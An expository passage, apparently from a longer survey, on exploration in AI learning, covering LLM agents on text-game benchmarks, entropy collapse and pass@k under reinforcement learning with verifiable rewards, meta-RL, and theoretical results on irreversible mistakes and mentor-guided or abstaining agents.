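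Bandits isolate the choice between exploring and exploiting, but they are a standard textbook problem, so a model may have learned to solve them in training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 20 text games with rules that contradict ordinary expectations. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. The agents were given their goal and the available actions but had to discover the rules over five attempts at each game, or ten attempts at each of the five hardest games.

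Li and colleagues tested 11 models in the same harness, and all of them improved with experience. Qwen 3.8 Max's average score rose the most, by 25.2 points between the early and late attempts, while GPT-5 Mini's rose by 9.2. In a separate comparison of memory methods, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when it could read the full record of its earlier attempts and only 0.3 when it had no record. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 with the record and lost 5.1 without it. The improvement therefore came mainly from remembered experience, as it did on the island.

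More elaborate memory methods did not always help. One method, EvoTest, rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, the new instructions ruled out many untried combinations, including one that would have worked. Giving the agent a full record of the attempt instead would have left it free to reconsider. With Kimi K3, the full record beat every method that condensed experience, but with Opus 5, EvoTest scored higher than the full record.

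Agents also stopped exploring without any such instruction. In one run of the gem game, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. In fixed games, where every attempt began from the same situation, agents changed their actions less between attempts than the three best human players of each game did. The average similarity between consecutive action sequences was 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for these players. After a worse attempt, the players reached a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents.

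Li and colleagues conclude that people reached higher peaks because they tried more varied strategies. The evidence is weak, because only 21 to 30 students played each game and the comparison uses only those with the highest peak scores. If 25 players were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of ten points, the best would still finish about 20 points above the average. Choosing players by their peaks also favours those who varied their play and happened to succeed.

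Even with this advantage, the best human player of each game had a peak score that averaged 84.3, only slightly above the 81.8 of Opus 5 in Claude Code. Over all attempts, Opus 5 averaged 62.3, compared with 53.5 for the human players. If the agents did explore less, they made up for it by more consistently using what they found. They were also better at games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation, and some wrote programs to work out the hidden rules.

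Exploration did not solve every problem. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 had information on which rooms were safe for which guests, but it assigned rooms one guest at a time and had no safe room left for a later guest. It needed to plan ahead, and more trials of the rooms would not have provided new information.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Most models learned more slowly in these games than in versions where nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu changed, because they had remembered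 which choice worked but not why.

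## Exploration during the training of language models

The agents on the island and in the games learned by rereading text, and the models behind them did not change. How readily a model tries something new depends partly on its training, which often includes trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests.

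### Learning from checkable answers

A widely used algorithm, GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its own probabilities.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
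4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

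The model can learn a solution only after producing it. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, the probability that a batch of 16 contains at least one correct attempt is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.16 per cent. About one batch in 625 does, and the rest give the model no correct attempt to learn from. If the success rate is 10 per cent, 81 per cent of batches contain a correct attempt.

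In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) describe a coding model whose success rate had dropped to 2 per cent by step 200. The model made a group of eight attempts at each problem, and about 85 per cent of these groups gave it nothing to learn from because every attempt failed. Doubling the number of attempts would still have left 72 per cent of groups without a success.

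### The fall in policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its choices. At each position in a text it is

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), summed over every possible next token x,

and researchers average it over many positions. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, 0.06 if one has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, and zero if the model always picks the same token.

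Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless something is done to protect it. They trained 11 open models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain, according to a summary published in June 2025. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

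R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the score on test problems and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, the predicted score is b − a, and the model has no variety left to trade for further improvement.

Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces what the model already does. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the technical guide to Cui and colleagues' method, explains that entropy falls when a likely token has a high advantage and rises when a rare token does. Likely tokens appear in most of the successful attempts, so entropy usually falls. The shopping assistant that kept returning to Amazon was stuck in a similar loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

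The formula describes training runs without any measure to preserve entropy, so it does not prove that a model must lose entropy to improve. Some of the gain does seem to come from making already likely answers more likely. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly lowered entropy for ten training steps, using a single problem without its answer. Scores improved at least as much as with training on thousands of examples.

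Average entropy is also a poor predictor of how well a model will perform. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of two sizes. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model solved 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems. Preserving more entropy did not consistently raise scores. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) points out that too much entropy is also harmful, because random variation obscures the learning signal.

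### New solutions or more reliable old ones

A model that scores higher after training may have found new solutions, or it may only produce its old ones more often. To distinguish these cases, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 40 per cent, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

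In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models (the same models before RLVR) caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

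With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also made a trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts, so the loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

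Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that longer training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their method tries to sustain exploration through measures such as periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift. They argued that narrowing appears mainly in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can teach much more elsewhere.

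In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's models question by question, with thousands of attempts at most questions. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these changes are luck, because a question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in that many attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

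The individual tasks give some support to both sides:

| Task | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | With many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | Both reach 100% at 2,048 |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | Base model 40%, ProRL 30% at 1,024 |

On three other tasks, including a different version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' argument about where to expect gains. But losses outside mathematics still outnumbered gains by 113 to 39.

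Research published in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only problems that the base model had failed to solve, and found that some became solvable during training. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, because it loses other solutions at the same time. The paper also sorted problems by how often the model solved them and trained on one class at a time. Training on the hardest class raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier classes could lower it.

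*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traced the loss, in one number puzzle with several solutions, to how the model began its solutions. Training made the model much less likely to begin an alternative solution, but it could still complete one if the researchers supplied the opening. Changing how the model chose its opening recovered up to 38 per cent of the solution coverage without lowering its success on the first attempt.

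Training does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its pass@1 on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They interpret this as sharpening, since the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. That is reasonable for most of the gain, but a few new discoveries would also raise pass@256.

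The dispute is partly about what counts as a new solution. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually solve every problem. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, the solution is not new in this strict sense, but a user who makes ten attempts will now almost certainly get it, and before training almost certainly would not have. The experiments show that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, sometimes finds new ones, and often loses rare ones. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit for larger models or much longer training.

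### Rewarding exploration

The simplest remedy for falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Clip-Higher relaxes the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, which mainly helps rare tokens. Cui and colleagues targeted the tokens most responsible for the fall. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises large changes to them.

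In Cui and colleagues' tests, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did late in training. It raised average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. On a difficult 2024 competition, the larger model's score rose from 21.8 to 36.8 per cent. Clip-Higher, the stronger baseline, reached 35.6 per cent on that competition, but its average gain across the seven sets was much smaller.

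These methods can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the score of a model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its attempts ran to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer. Because nearly every attempt failed, there was hardly any training signal to help the model recover.

A bonus can also favour particular kinds of uncertainty. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found that entropy tends to be high at words that connect logical steps, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work. They added a small entropy term to the advantage and reported higher pass@k. However, high entropy at individual words does not guarantee varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers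 fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model reached a narrower range of answers by more varied routes.

### Learning how to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploring well instead of adding a bonus for variety. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, developed a version called LaMer. The agent has up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The value of an action in attempt n is

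G = g + Σ γ^(m−n) g_m, summed over the later attempts m,

where g is the discounted reward still to come in the current attempt, g_m is the total discounted reward in attempt m, and γ is a discount between attempts. A failed first attempt can therefore earn credit if it leads to a later success.

The discount factor γ determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for its first success, and each guess has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. The agent can instead spend its first attempt looking around, after which each remaining attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on single attempts favours guessing, which is worth 0.4, over looking around, which is worth 0. With three attempts and γ = 0.6, guessing is still slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.57. With γ = 0.9, guessing is worth 0.73 and looking around is worth 0.88, so the agent should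 look around first.

Yulun Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Minesweeper and a simulated shopping site. They compared LaMer with prompting methods and with several ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, of which GiGPO was the strongest. LaMer and the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms used the same number of attempts for each update. The table gives success rates.

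| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

No prompting method got above 13 per cent on any of these tasks, even with three attempts. On Minesweeper and shopping, LaMer's agents did worse than GiGPO's on the first attempt but gained far more from later ones. This is what we would expect if they used early attempts to gather information. Their behaviour was also more varied than that of ordinarily trained agents, though less varied than the base model's.

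Reflection accounted for much of the benefit. Agents that kept only a record of their earlier attempts solved 34.8 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles, while those that kept only their reflections solved 56.4 per cent. LaMer also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on two kinds of household task absent from its training, with success rates of 81.0 and 50.2 per cent, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

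This is good evidence that training can teach a model to explore, at least in tasks similar to those it practised. But an agent that hit a mine was given the same board again, and resetting without a penalty can make agents careless, as it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Pretraining as a substitute for exploration

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This pretraining gives it the results of human exploration, and RLVR would hardly work without it. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, whereas the base models Yue and colleagues tested often found correct solutions to hard problems within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues think RLVR alone would be unlikely to give advanced reasoning to GPT-2, a much weaker model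 from 2019.

Further training by imitation can also teach a model solutions that its own attempts do not reach. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models trained with RLVR. Wu and colleagues compared imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and problems. They measured the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Imitation raised or maintained this share on all six sets of test problems, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On one set, reinforcement learning solved more problems with a single attempt (40.8 against 36.0 per cent), but imitation solved more with 256 (66.9 against 55.1 per cent).

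Like Rogers's copiers, the imitating model depends on another model's exploration. DeepSeek-R1 had learned through reinforcement learning, so its student was copying the results of that trial and error.

Too much imitation can make later exploration harder. Aphale and Liu trained a coding model to imitate worked solutions to 5,000 problems, stopped at different points, and then applied reinforcement learning. Longer imitation improved the model's initial performance but lowered the best pass@10 it later reached from 81 to 48 per cent. Extra measures to preserve entropy during reinforcement learning did not close the gap. A second model did not show this reversal, and the test had only 40 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

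Human records are most useful for problems that resemble ones people have already solved and written down. They don't include facts nobody has recorded, such as the simulated island's rule about the rock. Pretraining can help an agent guess that throwing the rock is worth trying, but the agent can only learn the rule by throwing it or by learning from another agent that has.

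## Proofs about mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction on every trial has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first 100 trials. Its chance of surviving 5,000 is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. Learning can take far more trials, and the six-legged robot's map of gaits took 40 million trials to build.

The risk may change as the agent learns. If it is ε₁ on the first trial, ε₂ on the second and so on, the chance of surviving t trials is

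(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_t).

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses this product to show that an agent has no chance of surviving indefinitely if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Survival can also be impossible in the long run if the risk falls too slowly. For example, if the risk on trial k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of surviving t trials is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If the risk falls faster, as 1/(k + 1)², the agent has a 50 per cent chance of surviving forever.

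### Ergodicity

Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning leaves this problem out by assuming ergodicity. In an ergodic environment, an agent in any state can reach every other state with probability 1 if it follows a suitable policy. A robot that falls down the stairs, for example, can always get back up them. Every mistake then causes a limited loss that later rewards can make up for, so the learner can safely try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that such an environment contains no real danger.

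The 20-step combination lock is ergodic if a wrong press sends the agent back to the start, but not if it destroys the lock. Regular resets have much the same effect as ergodicity, as does the bandit models' rule that every option stays available. An agent designed for low regret in ergodic environments will fall into a trap if there is one.

Shaik and Venkataraman measured how often a simulated robot arm made a mistake it could not undo. The arm learned to move an object around a table, and an object that fell off the edge stayed out of reach for good. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent as the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge. With resets, it was zero. To check that the edge had not simply made the task harder, they put a shelf just below it, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as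 before, but the arm could retrieve them, and no run ended with the object out of reach.

Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. According to Gopnik, this protection makes childhood a good time to explore.

### Asymptotic optimality

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to a good learner without the assumption. Their agent may be in any environment that a computer program could simulate, including one that keeps changing or never returns to an earlier state. Nothing restarts. Each reward r lies between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy π at time t is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on:

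V^π = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …).

The weights γ are the agent's discounts. A value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point, after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Suppose one option succeeds two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better option with probability approaching 1, while a weakly optimal agent can still have occasional bursts of bad choices, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

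This standard is modest because it requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent trapped in a pit meets it even if its reward is zero forever, because no policy could do better from there, so V* is also zero.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that meets the strong version, at least in theory. It is called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, each planned to gain as much information as possible about which environment it is in. The more information it expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step. Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero.

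An agent can keep exploring forever even if its probability of exploring falls to zero. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t makes only about 14 exploratory moves, on average, in its first million steps. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent will explore infinitely often.

### Why such an agent tries everything

Suppose an agent can press a red button whenever it likes, and that every press so far has gone badly. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will press it again, infinitely often. The argument runs by contradiction:

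1. Suppose that the agent presses the button n times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until press n + 1, and that gives the maximum reward forever after that press.
3. A program that can simulate the real world needs only a small addition to simulate the second one, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in both.
4. As long as the agent leaves the button alone, its experiences are the same in both worlds, and so is its behaviour.
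5. In the second world, pressing the button has a value of 1. The agent's own policy is worth less than that, and the gap never closes.
6. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts step 3.

Step 5 relies on the assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. Rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often, as long as they do not stay near it. If somebody gave the agent near-maximal rewards forever, it could safely stop exploring, but the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, would still try everything.

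The result, the Try Everything Lemma, covers plans as well as single actions. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will carry out every plan that a program could specify, of any length, from that situation infinitely often. No number of failures rules a plan out, because the next attempt might lead to paradise. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to try.

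### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem follows quickly. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would bring the event about with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan again and again. After N separate attempts, the probability that the event has still not happened is at most

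(1 − ε)^N.

If ε is 0.001 and N is 5,000, this is the 0.7 per cent from the opening example. Because N grows without limit, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time, so such an agent might survive a danger that comes up less and less often.

The paper's title refers to one event, the agent's own destruction. Because the theorem holds for any event, Cohen and colleagues do not have to settle whether destruction means that every later reward is zero, that the agent's actions no longer affect anything, or something else. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. A person or an autopilot that had no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its power to act. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program,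 which never had that power.

An agent cannot protect itself by fencing off a cliff, because it will eventually try taking down the fence and walking over the edge. Only a fence that the agent can never remove would prevent the fall. "Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for a machine whose designers have made it permanently unable to destroy itself, since it could still do a great deal of useful work.

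The theorem also does not predict how long any particular agent will last. Suppose an agent carries out a dangerous plan with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. It has a 98.6 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps, and that chance does not fall to one half until about step 10³⁰¹. An agent that explores heavily at the start could be destroyed within minutes, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two agents. It is still strong evidence against asymptotic optimality as a design goal.

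### Goals that escape the theorem

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises the reward it expects given its beliefs, need not be asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives no reward until an unknown date, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to the date never coming, 25 per cent to its having already come, and the remaining 25 per cent to later dates. Its discount factor is 0.9.

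Always choosing A is worth 0.5. Trying B once at the start, and staying with it only if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries B at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that B will ever pay falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent goes back to A for good. If the date was step 101, it will never find out.

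The agent avoids the theorem by accepting that possible loss. But Bayes optimality does not make it safe, because an agent will press a fatal button if its initial beliefs make the button look harmless and rewarding.

Designers can also give the agent knowledge that excludes some environments. The lemma assumes that the agent must do well even in a world where only the thousandth leap from a cliff is rewarded. If the designers rule out such worlds, the proof no longer applies, but the agent's safety then depends on whether they are right.

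A third possibility is to ask only that the agent does as well as some benchmark, such as a human expert.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show why a learner needs some kind of help. The agent has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every reward is 1, and the other to Hell, where every reward is 0. The agent cannot leave either place, and nothing indicates which action leads where.

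Suppose the agent chooses the left-hand action with probability p. The agent's expected regret over T steps is about p × T if Heaven is on the right and about (1 − p) × T if Heaven is on the left. One of these is at least T/2 whatever p is, so no rule can guarantee low regret. Adding a safe third action with a reward of 0.1 would let the agent avoid Hell, but it would then receive 0.9 less per step than in Heaven, so without further assumptions it cannot guarantee both safety and success.

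Plaut and colleagues describe three kinds of assumptions that researchers have used to avoid this problem. Most researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error. Some give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, for instance by telling it exactly which actions are catastrophic, and a few let it ask for help.

Plaut and colleagues group asymptotic optimality with approaches that assume agents can recover from mistakes, although it allows traps. An agent that has chosen Hell gets the best reward available there, so it counts as successful on every later step. They describe this as measuring regret relative to prior errors, because the comparison restarts after each mistake.

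### Mentee, an agent that defers to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores for itself. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. To learn, it hands control to a mentor, who picks the next action. The mentor must be someone who can be trusted not to cause the harm in question, such as a pilot if the task is flying, but doesn't have to be an expert.

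Mentee has to decide when to defer. It keeps a set of beliefs about the environment and another about how the mentor behaves, and calculates how much both would be likely to change if the mentor acted for the next m steps. The probability of deferring is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, ηV/m}, summed over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1.

V is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring that began k steps ago, and η is a constant that sets how eager the agent is to learn. The terms with k above zero give Mentee some chance of finishing a long stretch of mentoring it has already begun. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β is always a valid probability.

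Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, provided that it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. Its probability of deferring to the mentor, β, goes to zero, and in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point. The first result holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration fades. If β stayed above some positive level, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible because its initial uncertainty is finite. The second holds because once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch if its own policy were earning less.

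In a test on a grid of 100 cells, each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points at every step from then on. An agent that enters five unknown cells has only a 33 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, which made the test easy in one respect, but it otherwise moved at random, so it was easy to beat. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more points than Inq, two weakly optimal agents and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, while the other learners explored until they fell into traps.

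Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but on an ordinary step it can still destroy itself by misjudging an action that looks rewarding. Its value would then match the mentor's only because the mentor could do no better in the same trap.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues close this gap with a stricter measure of regret. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each act for T steps, and subtract the agent's expected total reward from the mentor's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. They require both this regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. The agent then comes close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

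The agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to new ones. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, π(s) is what the mentor would do in s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states. The paper's example is a pair of X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If L were 0.02 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor would treat the smaller one could add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the danger rose sharply above 3 millimetres, the two X-rays would not be similar, so a good description of the states would have to place them far apart.

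The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The agent observes its state and guesses what the mentor would do.
2. It looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it acts on its guess.
5. On a small random share of steps, it also asks what the mentor would have done and uses the answer to improve its guesses.

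Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is the result of a trade-off. With about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong guesses. The threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), so by local generalisation each wrong guess adds at most about that much risk. Multiplying the two gives a total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)). A catastrophe costs at most one point on each of T steps, which brings the expected loss to T × T^(−1/(2n+2)), and this equals the bound. The table gives these quantities for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

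| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for asking | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Wrong guesses | 32 | 2 |
| Share of steps with a question | 3% | 53% |
| Average loss per step | 0.03 | 0.53 |

With one dimension, the agent soon manages largely on its own. With ten, the bound allows it to lose about half the maximum reward, and it would need about 10³³ steps to bring the average loss down to 0.03. These are upper limits, so an agent may do better in practice. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that giving the agent some data in advance would help, because it would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

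Earlier guarantees for agents with a mentor, published in 2019 by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, covered only environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can eventually ask about every state. But Kosoy's result is stronger in one respect, because the agent's reward approaches the optimum even when the mentor's does not, provided the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor could meet the guarantee and still make a mistake it cannot undo.

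The algorithm also needs to measure perfectly how far each new state is from earlier ones. In practice, it must recognise every unfamiliar situation, a problem that machine learning has not solved. If the agent mistakes a strange state for a familiar one, it acts on its guess when it should have asked, and the proof no longer applies.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to reach. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either abstains, which gives it zero reward and no information, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

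Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose that committing at distance d from the familiar situation gives a reward of 1 − Ld. The expected loss is at least L times the average distance, minus 1. If, for example, the chance of a distance greater than d is 1/d, half of all situations lie within a distance of 2, but the average distance is infinite and so is the expected loss. This is a serious problem for broad, shallow search. Such a search was safe for the greedy learner with many options only because no single trial could do unlimited harm. The result does not apply when the average distance is finite, although one early trial could still cause a very large loss.

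Caution has limits too. Consider a version of Heaven or Hell in which the agent can also choose not to commit. Every situation lies at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and there are two possible worlds. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 1 − LT in the second. If the agent ever commits, it risks losing LT − 1 in a single round, and if it never does, it may forgo a reward of 1 in all T rounds. Either way, its regret grows in proportion to T in one of the worlds.

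Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. Mistakes inside the region can be bad, but the radius limits how bad. With n dimensions, the regret is at most of the order of

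T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The last term is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution of situations, the whole bound eventually grows more slowly than T, but this can take many rounds. With one dimension and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million if we ignore constants. An agent that abstained every time could lose at most one million, so the bound only becomes informative at some T above 20 million.

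Liaw and Plaut add that no error in their model is irreparable in the strictest sense. The model contains no traps, and a loss that ruins a thousand-round run becomes negligible over a long enough one. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, but a self-driving car in fast traffic cannot decline to act, and an animal that stays at an empty berry patch will starve.

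## Methods for exploring safely and how they were tested

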